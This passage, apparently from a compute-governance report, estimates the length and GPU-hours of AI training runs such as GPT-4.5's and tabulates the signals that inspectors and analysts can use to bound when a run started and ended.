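In the longer of the two rival accounts, the run would have taken 186 to 213 days. A lognormal curve through Epoch AI's percentiles for run length gives only about a 4% chance of 186 days or more, which seems low for a plan that a well-sourced article described. Yet on 63,000 chips, a run of that length would have used 282 million to 323 million GPU-hours, which is almost entirely within Epoch AI's range of 107 million to 320 million. The uncertainty about the chips makes that range wide enough to include the right total even if the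 estimated length is seriously wrong.

Under the chained account, the range of 90 to 165 days describes only the first run. Suppose that run lasted from 15 May to 15 September, and the second from 15 October to 30 November. The calendar span is 199 days and the active time, ignoring short stops, is 169 days. If both runs used all the chips, calculating GPU-hours from the span would overstate them by 18%, and leaving out the second run would understate them by 27%. The understatement would fall to 9% if the second run used a quarter of the chips.

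### The signals compared

The table lists what each signal can contribute to the limits an analyst sets. Precision here means how closely the signal dates the event it records, which may not be the start or end of a run.

| Signal | What it bounds | Usual precision | Who can observe it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past run lengths | The length, but neither date | A factor of three | Anyone | Chained runs can last much longer |
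| Site power in satellite images | Earliest start at that site | Six to twelve weeks | Anyone who buys images | The run began at another site |
| Hourly electricity use | Earliest start and latest end of a run that fills the site | About an hour | Utilities and grid operators | Other work keeps the chips busy |
| Rhythm of the power draw | Start, pauses and end | About ten minutes; at least 96% of windows detected in simulation, with 1% false alarms | An inspector with a fast meter at the site | Other loads have a similar cycle, or batteries remove it |
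| Company statements | Latest start or latest end | Days to months | Anyone | Vague wording about the model or the stage |
| Leaks | Start or end | About a month | Journalists, then anyone | One source looks like several |
| Hiring and staff moves | Neither date firmly | Months | Anyone, for public adverts | Similar changes happen without a run |
| Computing bills | Maximum length | A quarter to a year | Investors, and the public after a filing | Most of the money pays for other work |
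| Release or first documented use | Latest end | One day | Anyone | Pretraining ended months earlier |
| Knowledge cutoff | Earliest end of the last stage that added facts | Months | Anyone who can question the model | The developer added facts after pretraining |
| Reports under the EU AI Act | Length | One significant figure | The AI Office, on request | The form has no start or end date |
| Readings from the chips | Start, pauses and end | About a minute in principle | An inspector with access to the chips | They do not identify the model |
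| Checkpoints with dated hashes | Latest date for each checkpoint | One day | An inspector with the developer's records | Undeclared runs leave no record |

Combining two signals helps more when their errors have different causes. Two leaks about the same run may come from one person, but a leak and a power reading seldom share an error. The power reading can show that a site was busy from May to September, and the leak can identify the model. An analyst still has to check that the leak is about that site. This would have been difficult for GPT-4.5 because OpenAI trained it on several clusters at once.
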